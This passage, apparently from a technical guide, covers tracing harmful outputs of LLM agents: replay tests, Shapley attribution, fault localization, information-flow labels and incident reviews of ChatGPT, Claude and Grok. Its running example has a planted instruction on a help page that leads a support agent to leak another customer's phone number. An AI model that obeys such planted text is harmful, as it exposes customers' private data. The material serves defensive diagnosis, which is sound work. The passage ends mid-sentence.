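Redrawing an action measures how far the outcome depended on chance from that step on, so it cannot expose a fault that repeats every time. If the lookup tool always returns B's record for A's order, the model will get B's record even if its action is redrawn twenty times. The engineer has to replace the observation to find this fault.

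Replacing observations can also test what a bad tool result would do. *AgentCheck* (2026) sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' responses. The five agent configurations it tested passed 86% to 100% of trials, depending on the fault, when the fault was in the tool's execution, but only 42% to 52% when it was in the quality of the returned data. A wrong but well-formed customer record is a data-quality fault, so the shop should not count on its agent to notice one.

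Swapping the fine-tuned model for the original comes closest to testing for a memorised ticket. But if B's digits appear anywhere in the context, a leak that stops after the swap could mean either that the fine-tuned model had memorised the ticket or that the original model copies less from its context. The swap is informative only in a run whose context doesn't contain those digits.

### Why redrawing an early step misleads

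One re-run proves little, so Shah runs each altered version many times and reports the rate of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. For example, if 2 of 20 re-runs leak B's number, the 95% interval for the true leak rate is about 3% to 30%.

Another complication is that redrawing an action also redraws everything that comes later. Suppose the planted instruction is the source, and the agent takes three actions. First, it looks up A's order. Then it either obeys the planted instruction and looks up B's order, which happens 30% of the time, or ignores it. Finally, it writes an email that quotes whatever it has found. In the recorded run, the email leaked B's order.

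| Action redrawn | Redrawn along with it | Re-runs that leak | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up A's order | 2 and 3 | 30% | −70 points |
| 2. Obey the planted line | 3 | 30% | −70 points |
| 3. Write the email | Nothing | 100% | 0 |

Nothing was wrong with the first action, but it appears to matter as much as the second because redrawing it gives the agent another chance to ignore the planted line. Shah's *point-of-commitment* rule therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is action 2, the last step where redrawing could still have prevented the leak.

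The verdict can depend on how many re-runs are done. If a rewritten email leaves the number out 5% of the time by chance, twenty re-runs will probably be too few to distinguish that from zero, but two hundred will probably be enough, and the rule will then select action 3. Requiring a minimum effect size, as well as an interval that excludes zero, would prevent this. The rule also identifies only the decision, so the engineer still has to remove the line from the context to trace the leak back to the help page.

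*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of success at successive points in a run by restarting the agent from reconstructed states. It applies this method to 107 failed runs by two coding agents on real software bugs and compares the results with the mistakes marked by four language-model judges. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. A step can look wrong without having caused the run to fail, and re-running the agent from that step can show whether it did.

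### Two causes at once

Changing one thing at a time gives misleading numbers when two faults interact. Suppose a leak happens only if the retriever brings up B's old ticket and the code also skips a redaction filter that removes phone numbers. In another version, B's number is in both a retrieved ticket and the session cache, and either is enough to cause the leak. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of a leak when only the faults in the set *S* are present.

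| Faults present | Both needed (ticket, skipped filter) | Either enough (ticket, cache) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If both faults are necessary for the leak, repairing either one lowers the leak's probability from 1 to 0. Each fault therefore has an effect of 1, and the effects sum to 2 although there was only one leak. If either fault alone is enough to cause the leak, repairing just one leaves the probability at 1. Each fault then has an effect of 0, so neither appears to have caused the leak.

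The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, corrects both sums. It adds the faults one at a time, records how much each raises the probability of a leak, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over orders of [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* contains the faults that come before *i* in the order.

- **Both needed.** If the ticket comes first, it adds 0 and the skipped filter then adds 1. If the filter comes first, it adds 0 and the ticket adds 1. Each averages ½.
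- **Either enough.** If the ticket comes first, it adds 1 and the cache then adds 0. If the cache comes first, it adds 1 and the ticket adds 0. Each again averages ½.

The values now sum to 1 in both cases, but they are identical even though the two cases need different repairs. Restoring the filter ends the first leak, while the second continues until the shop has dealt with both the ticket and the cache. An engineer who sees only "½ and ½" cannot tell which case it is. It is better to keep the table, or at least to run two kinds of test, one that repairs a single fault and leaves the rest, and one that repairs everything except a single fault. The leak stops in every one of these runs if both faults are necessary, and continues in every one if either fault alone is enough to cause it.

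Shah checked the calculation on small artificial models with known answers. In one, the outcome is bad only if two specific steps out of three both go wrong. The exact total effect is 1 − *q*² = 0.91, so *q*, the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, is 0.3. The probability of a bad outcome is therefore 0.09 when the tool redraws both steps, 0.3 when it keeps one recorded mistake, and 1 when it keeps both. Each of the two steps then has an exact Shapley value of ½ [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for them, and about 0 for the irrelevant third step. In another model, where only the middle of three steps mattered, the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified that step.

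These checks show that the estimators work when the model of the run is right. Shah did not validate them on real agents, and the demonstration on a support agent used mocked tools. We don't yet know how often the method would find a known fault in a working pipeline.

### Correcting a step and continuing

Redrawing has the agent try again, while other methods supply a correction. Supplying a correction tests more directly whether an error meets the definition of decisive, but it requires a source for the correction.

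*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to propose the corrections. The model was given the failed run, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting from the first step, it proposed a small correction to each step in turn, which was not supposed to reveal the whole solution, and the system continued from there. The run was labelled with the first step whose correction turned failure into success. Together with failures made by corrupting successful runs, this produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems.

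The procedure tends to blame early steps, because a corrector that knows the answer can put a hint into a step that was fine, and the search stops at the first success. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studies agents that search for information in several rounds, notes the same possible bias in two methods that test the earliest repair first. It also separates two experiments that are easy to confuse. Correcting a step and regenerating everything after it tests whether the system would have recovered. Correcting a step but keeping the later evidence as recorded tests whether that evidence would have supported a right answer.

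*AgenTracer* used its labels to train a small model that reads logs. Given the correct answer, this model found the faulty step in 42.9% of the automatically assembled systems' runs in Who&When, compared with 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Without the answer, the trained model scored 37.3% and Claude 38.8%. On the hand-built system, the trained model scored 20.7% in both conditions, while Claude scored 17.2% with the answer and 19.0% without it, a difference of one or two runs out of 58. The result is impressive for a model of that size, but the margins are too small to show that labels from re-runs improved diagnosis.

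Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, use replay to test a suspicion about one particular failure. Their method works in four stages:

1. A model divides the log into attempts, each beginning with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected step and gives a reason.
3. It rewrites the plan or the instruction that the coordinating agent gave at that step.
4. The system restores a saved checkpoint, makes the edit and continues, three times over.

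If at least two of the three re-runs succeed, the suspicion counts as validated. If the agents carry out the edit and still make little or no progress, it counts as refuted. If they do not carry it out, the test is usually inconclusive.

| Tasks | Re-runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (in Who&When) | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
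| GAIA (in Who&When) | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems that a different agent system attempted, 49.0% of the re-runs succeeded.

One refuted suspicion concerned a question about a train's arrival time. The model's diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The edited instruction was to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edited instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the method solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

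If the output is still unsafe after a suspected component is repaired, that component may still be a source, because a second source may be enough to cause the failure by itself. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each rescue the same failed task. In 9 of the 14 GAIA runs whose Who&When labels they considered uncertain, the log contained several separate attempts, each of which could have its own decisive error. For these runs, a list of repairs that work is a better answer than a single step number.

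Chen and colleagues used a shorter test on TraceElephant. A model proposes up to three suspected steps and writes down what each should have produced. The method then replays the run, changes the input at the suspected step, continues for three more steps, and compares those steps with the expected output. Step accuracy rose by three points, or six or seven more runs out of 220. Chen and colleagues report this as a 10% improvement, which is the relative gain. They stopped after three steps because many failures came from weaknesses in the system's design that one correction could not overcome. The test therefore shows whether a correction improves the agent's next few steps, but not whether it would have prevented the failure.

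Some methods predict part of the re-run instead of executing it. *CausalFlow* (2026) corrects single steps in mathematics, programming and web tasks, and reports that many failures need only a local repair. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it executes the rest of the run after each correction where it can and predicts it where it cannot. A predicted continuation has the same weakness as a judge's reading of the log.

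### The unchanged re-run as a control

A run that succeeds after a correction might also have succeeded without one. *MASIF* (2026) measured this by replaying failed runs from the same point with and without correcting a flawed step. In four of seven combinations of agent system and task, the corrected replay clearly rescued more runs than the unchanged one. On GSMPlus problems, with the same type of agent system as in *DoVer*, the unchanged replay rescued 42.1% of failed runs, and correcting the step brought no clear further benefit.

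That casts doubt on *DoVer*'s 49.0%. Much of its success on these problems could have come from simply trying again, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the sets of failed runs differ and the models may too. Ma and colleagues compared their method on GAIA with two forms of self-criticism, which rescued none of 26 failed runs, but neither form is an unchanged replay from the same step.

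How often a re-run succeeds without any repair varies a great deal between systems, so each investigation needs its own control rather than a general correction. Canale and Soulis cite a dataset, SymFail, in which unguided re-runs repaired only 6.9% of failures. In their own benchmark, Canale and Soulis restore the run to the suspected step and continue it several times with the proposed replacement, then several times with the agent's original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the repair. Suppose the shop's pipeline leaks in 12 of 20 unchanged replays and in 1 of 20 with the correct order record. Correcting the record then lowers the leak rate by 55 percentage points. The 8 unchanged replays that did not leak don't count toward the repair's effect, because they succeeded without it.

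As Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, REFLECT (Lin and colleagues, 2026) inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and runs the agent again. It compares the result with two control runs, one with a placebo message and one with a repair at the wrong step. The placebo shows whether any extra message would have helped, and the misplaced repair shows whether the location mattered. The second comparison is more useful for finding the origin of a fault.

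### Inserting an error into a good run

Another way to get a known cause is to insert an error into a successful run. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures made this way. Its makers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast*. They replayed the recorded steps before the error exactly, using stored tool results, and let the agent continue from there. They object that *AgenTracer* regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the inserted error may differ from the original, but they do not report how often this happens.

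With the earlier steps fixed, the inserted error is a much more credible cause of the failure than a step that an annotator picked from a log. It is still not certain to be the cause, because an agent that samples its actions might have failed after that point anyway. Measuring how often that happens requires running the agent repeatedly from the same point without the error.

Judges also score much higher on these inserted errors than on natural ones. In *ReCast*'s tests, GPT-5.6 Luna read the log step by step and found the faulty step in 63.6% of the runs in Who&When Pro, but in 32.0% and 19.0% of the runs in the two parts of Who&When. Differences in length and task may contribute to the gap.

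*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions that inserted errors should meet before a benchmark treats them as evidence. Each error should match a documented kind of failure, and a person should confirm that it is a real fault. A simple rule that looks only for traces of the insertion should not find it, and altered runs should otherwise resemble clean ones. The label must also be independent of the methods under test. Zhao and colleagues applied these conditions to two sets of errors they had made themselves. A simple rule detected one set perfectly, and the evidence for the other was insufficient, so they did not base any conclusions on either set.

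### Whether the restored run is the same run

All of this assumes that restoring the pipeline returns it to its earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested that assumption in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model so the model could not cause differences between runs. At 24 points they saved a snapshot, restored it, and compared what followed with the original run.

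The restored snapshots were identical to the originals byte for byte, but the continuation still differed from the live run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The random number generator caused the difference. A program draws its random numbers in order from a fixed sequence that depends on a starting value, the seed. The live run had already used part of the sequence, but the restored process had the same seed and started again from the beginning, so the tools failed on different calls. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the sequence, all 24 points matched at both failure rates.

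Two obvious checks would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed at every point, because they all started from the same wrong position. The final results also agreed, because the program retried failed calls until they succeeded. Only a comparison with the live run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating all the earlier steps, revealed the difference. The experiment does not show how much such differences would change the behaviour of an agent controlled by a language model.

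Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask researchers to publish a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. They found none in the work on DoVer, REFLECT, Who&When Pro or Causal Agent Replay. Replay must be identical to support a claim about what would have happened in a particular run, but a claim about how often the pipeline leaks needs only restored runs that behave like the original ones on average.

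For the shop, the session cache is the part most likely to be lost. It may exist only in a running process's memory, and its entries may expire within the hour. An engineer who restores the database and replays A's run the next day will then see no leak, and may conclude that the original happened by chance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had a similar problem in a second environment. They restored copies of its database files, but the program kept using the databases already in its memory and raised no error.

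An engineer also has to decide how far back to restore the pipeline. Suppose the agent had copied B's number into A's customer record before it wrote the email. Deleting the copying step from the conversation would leave the altered record in the database, and the agent could read the number from there. The re-run has to start from the pipeline's state before the record changed.

### Hosted models, lasting actions and cost

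Many agents use a model that runs on a vendor's servers, where exact replay may be impossible. The output can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Computers round arithmetic results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Shah points out that the order depends partly on how many other requests the server handles at the same time. A tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it. A local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

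Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model at temperature 1 with the same seed, and none of four comparable calls gave the same answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four calls is a small sample, and the vendor may have ignored the seed. A team using a hosted model should therefore plan to compare leak rates over many runs.

Tools that act on the world need more care. Replaying A's run exactly would send A another email with B's number in it, and replaying a refund agent's run would pay the customer twice. Shah uses mocked tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. The shop could do the same by having the email tool store messages instead of sending them. Reusing stored results works less well for lookups, because a changed run may look up an order that the original run didn't. The engineer then needs a test copy of the database as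 it stood during the original run, or has to stop the re-run there.

Few pipelines are set up to be re-run with one thing changed. Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When logs, so they collected new failures with a checkpoint at each step. They say that adding checkpoints to an agent system takes considerable engineering effort.

The number of model calls also grows quickly. Redrawing each of *n* actions *K* times, and continuing to the end each time, takes about *K* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 calls. With 20 repetitions, that is 120 calls for the three model calls in the shop's run and 25,500 for a 50-step run. This is why *DoVer* and Chen and colleagues first have a model read the log and suggest a few suspects. Exact Shapley values take even more calls because they require every combination of faults. Shah estimates them from a random sample of fault orderings within a fixed budget.

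The shop can avoid most of these runs by testing its five candidate sources instead of every step. Testing all 32 combinations of repaired and unrepaired sources, at 20 runs each, would take 640 runs, but 240 are enough to distinguish a single cause from two faults that cause the unsafe output only together, and from two that can each cause it alone. The shop needs 100 runs to repair one source at a time, 100 to leave one source unrepaired at a time, and 40 for the two controls, with nothing repaired and with everything repaired. The test is least reliable for the memorised ticket, because swapping the model is only a rough repair.

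## Testing the orchestration code and tracking data through it

An engineer can test the shop's orchestration code, including the session cache, with methods that predate language models. Code has a version history, and the engineer can record which parts of it ran.

### Code faults that look like model faults

| Fault in the code | Example from the shop | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated prompt | The code shortens the context to fit a limit and drops the rule against sharing contact details | The model ignores its instructions |
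| Wrong role | The code tags a help page as the shop's own instructions | The model obeys a stranger |
| Mixed sessions | The code delivers B's record to A's session | The model confuses two customers |
| Stale cache | The cache returns an address that A changed last month | The model invents a fact |
| Changed system prompt | An edit tells the agent to include every detail it has | The model has become careless |
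| Serving error | The server running the model picks an improbable token | The model writes gibberish |

(A *role* is the tag that marks each piece of the context as developer instructions, a user's message or a tool's result.)

A conventional program often crashes on bad data, but a language model writes a fluent reply from whatever text the code supplies, so the customer sees an odd sentence instead of an error message. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that the model had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced this to a change meant to save computing costs. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record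 of why it had made its earlier choices.

Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, studied 409 fixed bugs in five software packages for building agents. In one case, a managing agent returned an incomplete answer too early, which someone reading the trace would probably blame on the model's judgment. A quarter of the bugs were in the layer that connects the package to the model, and only 47% of the fixes to that layer came with a test. Some bugs made the trace itself incomplete or wrong, so an engineer who suspects the code can't assume that the trace is accurate.

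The study counted only bugs in the packages, so it doesn't show what share of agent failures come from code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. That conclusion is a judgement about a varied literature, not a measured rate.

### Checking the detector and the environment first

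The shop's evidence of a leak may be faulty. According to Jarmak, a check can fail because it didn't run properly on the intended output or because it can't tell good output from bad. A program that scans outgoing emails for other customers' phone numbers could have scanned yesterday's emails by mistake. It could also flag a number that A and B share because they live together. A quick test for both problems is to give the scanner one email with a known leak and one without.

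The test environment also has to match the one that failed. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the Claude Code bug because two unrelated experiments interfered. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The faulty change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

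### Comparing the code that ran in leaking and clean runs

*Spectrum-based fault localization* uses a record of which parts of a program ran in each of many runs. It gives a high score to parts that ran often in failing runs and seldom in successful ones. Among the scoring rules that Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, list is the Ochiai formula:

score(*c*) = *n*₍cf₎ / √[(*n*₍cf₎ + *n*₍uf₎)(*n*₍cf₎ + *n*₍cs₎)].

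Here *n*₍cf₎ is the number of failing runs in which part *c* ran, *n*₍uf₎ is the number of failing runs in which it did not, and *n*₍cs₎ is the number of successful runs in which it ran. A part that ran in every failing run and no successful one scores 1.

Suppose the shop examines 100 runs, 10 of which leaked another customer's number.

| Part | Leaking runs (of 10) | Clean runs (of 90) | Ochiai score |
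|---|---|---|---|
| Cache path | 9 | 3 | 9 / √(10 × 12) = 0.82 |
| Retriever | 10 | 90 | 10 / √(10 × 100) = 0.32 |

The retriever ran in every leaking run and every clean run, so its presence is weak evidence that it caused the leaks. The cache path is more likely to be the source. One leak occurred without it, which could mean that there is a second source or that the record of that run is incomplete.

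The score measures only correlation. If the code loads a customer's memory notes whenever it uses the cache, the notes will also score 0.82, and the engineer has to switch them off one at a time to find out which causes the leak. Any part that always runs scores 0.32 in this example, including the model, so the method can't show whether the model memorised a ticket. It can still test the retriever if the engineer records something more specific than whether it ran, such as whether it returned another customer's ticket.

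Ge and colleagues adapted the idea to agents, whose steps appear in the log as free text instead of named functions. Their method, FAMAS, reruns the failed task 20 times. A language model then reduces each log to triples of an agent, an action and the resulting state, and groups triples that mean the same thing. FAMAS scores each triple with another standard formula, Kulczynski2, adjusted for how typical the action is of that agent and how often it repeats. It returns the top-ranked triple from the original run as its answer.

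On the 184 runs of Who&When, the method did better than random guessing and the judges of the time:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o reading step by step, given the correct answer | 35.0% | 19.7% |
| Repeated runs scored with Ochiai | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.4% |

FAMAS found the step in 41.4% of the hand-built system's failures, which have longer logs, and in 23.8% of the others. With its adjustments, FAMAS found 14 more correct steps than Ochiai did. Ge and colleagues examined the settings on the same 184 runs they used for scoring, so the gain may be smaller on a new system. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent re-running the task and processing the logs. With five re-runs instead of 20, FAMAS found 46 steps on average instead of 54.

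Judges that only read the log, such as *DeFA*, have since exceeded these figures. The method also needs some re-runs to succeed and others to fail. A more basic limitation for the shop is that a cache read between two agent steps may not appear in any triple. The older version of the technique, applied to live runs with a record of which functions executed, suits that fault better.

### Finding the change that started the leak

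If today's version of the pipeline leaks data and last month's did not, the engineer can use *version bisection* to find the change that introduced the leak. The engineer tests the middle version, keeps the half of the history in which the behaviour changed, and repeats. With 64 candidate changes, this takes six rounds.

Each round needs more runs if the leak is intermittent. If a faulty version leaks in 10% of runs, there is a 12% chance that 20 runs will all be clean, and the search will then continue among the wrong versions. Bringing that chance below 1% takes 44 runs per round, or 264 runs over six rounds. The version history also has to cover changes outside the code. Someone may have edited the system prompt or rebuilt the document index, or a vendor may have updated a hosted model without any change on the shop's side.

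Bisection finds the change at which the leak began, but that change may cause the leak only in combination with an earlier one. Suppose the third change in a release removes the customer identifier from the cache key, which is harmless while each session has its own cache. If the sixth change makes all sessions share one cache, the leak begins there, and bisection identifies only the sixth change.

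*Delta debugging* searches for a small set of changes that together produce the failure. It removes groups of changes, keeps each removal that leaves the leak in place, and moves on to smaller groups. Here, neither changes 1–4 nor changes 5–8 cause the leak by themselves, so the procedure tries smaller removals. The leak persists after removing changes 1 and 2, then 7 and 8, then 4, and finally 5. Removing either of the two remaining changes stops it, so changes 3 and 6 cause the leak together.

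The same approach works on individual lines of a system prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. Two models scored 3% lower on one evaluation with the instruction in place, and Anthropic withdrew it.

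An engineer can also swap one component and hold the others fixed. An especially useful swap is to replace the model with a small program that saves its input and returns a fixed reply. The engineer gives every test customer a unique fake phone number, opens sessions for customers A and B at the same time, and searches A's saved context for B's number. If the number is there, the fault occurred before the model call. If it is absent from many runs, the memorised ticket becomes a more likely explanation, although the test may not have reproduced the right timing. When a swap keeps a real model, running both versions on the same customer messages and comparing the results message by message gives a more precise estimate of the swap's effect than comparing two unrelated samples.

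### Provenance labels

Testing relies on repeated runs, but *provenance labels* can provide evidence from a single run because every value carries a record of its sources. Security engineers use these labels for *information-flow control*, in which code checks the labels before releasing data. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a label identifies the event that produced a piece of data and includes a confidence score between 0 and 1.

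Labels spread through each operation. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, computes the label of a step *s* with inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ as

λ(*s*) = *pc* ⊔ λ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*x*ₙ),

where ⊔ combines labels and *pc* is the label of whatever determined that the step would run. The last term matters when data affects an action without appearing in it. If the agent sends an email only because B's record contains a complaint, the email reveals something about B even if it quotes nothing.

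It is easy to see which inputs went into a value in ordinary code, but not in a model call, because any word in the context might have influenced any word of the reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and says that, for now, the output has to take the labels of all the inputs. That rule misses no source in the context, but it also labels the reply with sources that contributed nothing.

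The result is *label creep*. In *APPA* (2026), a label contains the set of people allowed to read the data and a level of trust, and each new input can only shrink that set or lower that level. Suppose only A may read A's order record, and the retriever adds an old ticket that only B may read. No one may read the combined context, so the code blocks the email even if the model ignored the ticket. If the retriever adds other customers' tickets in most runs, the code will block most of the agent's emails.

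Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much a better arrangement of agents could limit this. They simulated random tasks of interdependent tool calls, without running a model. Some tools introduced sensitive data, and any agent that received it counted as sensitive for the rest of the task. They measured harm as the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or were made by a sensitive agent.

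With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through one coordinating agent raised the share of sensitive calls by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout, and arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about 3. Layouts with more direct links did better because data passed through fewer agents that didn't need it (the correlation between density of links and harm was −0.96). Spreading the work over more agents also helped, but if every agent can contact every other, going from 5 agents to 20 increases the links to monitor from 10 to 190. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also reduced the spread. No layout stopped the spread entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Their measure only approximates lost usefulness, since a sensitive call may not be blocked.

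Other designs change what the model sees. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a reply, then generates the reply again from those messages alone, so the new reply needs only their labels. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the FIDES system gives each variable its own label and can hide the variable's content from the model. The shop's model could write a placeholder for the phone number, and the code could fill in the number from a record labelled as A's. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* puts its own check in ordinary code that runs whenever the agent calls a tool, regardless of the model's output.

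Labels are most useful for finding a source when the model copied something, which *Ghost in the Agent* calls explicit propagation. Searching the labelled inputs for B's digits will show where they entered. The planted line on the help page is a case of implicit propagation, because it made the agent look up B's order but none of its words appear in the email. If no input carries B's label, the remaining possible sources are the model's weights and any path that the labels don't cover.

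The cache fault also tests how the shop assigns its labels. Code that labels a record according to the session reading it will mark B's record as A's, so the check will pass despite the fault. The code therefore has to label the record when it first reads it and keep that label attached. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires labels to persist across sessions, and one of its examples is a user's private budget reaching another user through the agent's memory.

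### ChatGPT's leak of March 2023

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traced the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that connected OpenAI's servers to a cache of user information. The servers shared a pool of connections, and each connection worked like two queues, one for requests and one for responses. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection could then receive another user's data.

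Usually the leftover data had the wrong type and caused an error. When the type happened to match, the server accepted the data as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that sharply increased cancellations. During the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed the payment-related information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active.

The evidence supports this explanation, because the bug accounts for complete, correctly formatted records appearing in the wrong account, and the server change coincides with the start of the exposure. OpenAI could not rule out a few earlier cases, which fits a flaw that was already in the library but rarely caused errors before the change. Bisecting OpenAI's own code would have led only to the server change, because the flaw was in the library. OpenAI patched the library, searched its logs to verify that only the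 right users could see each message, and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user requesting it.

The language model was not involved in this leak. The same bug in the shop's pipeline would put B's record into A's context, and the email would look like the model's mistake.

### Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025

The problems that users reported with Claude in August and September 2025 came from three overlapping faults in the systems that served the model. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which McAllister (2025) wrote for Anthropic, explains each fault separately.

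- **Routing.** From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a much longer context. This affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine load-balancing change on August 29 raised the share to 16% at its worst. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had persistent trouble while others had none.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on servers using Google's AI chips sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
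- **Token selection.** A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it. In late August engineers removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem.

Each bug caused different symptoms at different times, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

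The evidence is stronger for some faults than for others. The stray characters pointed directly to token generation, and Anthropic reversed the change responsible. The compiler bug was much harder to diagnose, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5. It had not reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but rolled that model back as a precaution. It also replaced the approximate selection method with an exact one. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) objected that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only prints results, whereas a proper unit test would check them automatically.

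### Grok's posts of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the model. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, stayed live for 16 hours, and added outdated instructions to the model's input.

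xAI removed parts of Grok's instructions and tested the results to find which parts mattered. It identified three passages, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to write engaging, humanlike replies. xAI concluded that these made Grok echo extremist content already in a thread.

The removal tests are better evidence than the timing, because Elon Musk had announced another Grok update only days earlier. But the statement doesn't give rates with and without each passage, so outsiders can't judge how large the effects were. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reproduces an objection from the historian Angus Johnston, who called the company's explanation "easily falsified" and disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok. Engadget reports Nazi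 references that no one had prompted, which weakens the claim that Grok was only echoing users, though the instructions could still have been a cause. The model must also have been capable of such replies, and running a different model with the same instructions would help show how much that mattered.

Days later, the newer Grok 4 gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. xAI said the model had no surname, so it searched the web for one and found a viral meme about the earlier posts (quoted in Willison, 2025). Removing the outdated instructions could not have prevented this, because the word came from a search result this time.

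## Finding the retrieved passage or tool output responsible

Even when the orchestration code works correctly, a harmful output can come from text in the model's context, such as a search result, an old ticket or a tool's output. The context for one model call may hold hundreds of such passages. *Context attribution* scores each passage by how much it contributed to the output.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that cause a statement from passages that merely support it. Searching the logged context for B's digits will find every passage that supports the number, but if three passages contain it, the search doesn't show which one the model used. The search also misses the planted line on the help page, which doesn't contain the digits.

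### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest score is *leave-one-out*. The engineer deletes one passage and measures how far the probability of the recorded output falls:

score(*s*ᵢ) = log *p*(*R* | *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without *s*ᵢ),

where *R* is the recorded output, *C* is the context and *s*ᵢ is the deleted passage. The model doesn't write a new email for this test. It reads the context followed by the old email, and one *forward pass* (a single run of the text through the network) gives the probability of every token in that email.

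Some methods replace the log-probability with the log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Suppose removing an old ticket from the context lowers the probability of B's digits from 0.80 to 0.02. The log-odds then fall from 1.4 to −3.9, a drop of 5.3. Log-odds suit a method that adds up the effects of several passages because, unlike probabilities, they aren't limited to values between 0 and 1.

The engineer should score only the digits, given the email text before them. Otherwise the greeting and the delivery date would also affect the score. But if the email has already introduced "the contact number", the score explains why the model wrote these digits, not why it gave a number at all. If the email repeats the number, the model may have copied the second instance from the first, in which case no passage will score highly for the second. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a reply that states a person's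 birth year and then their age. The age follows from the birth year already stated in the reply, so the passage containing the birth year may get no credit for the age.

### Removing random sets of passages

ContextCite, which much later work builds on or uses for comparison, deletes many passages at once:

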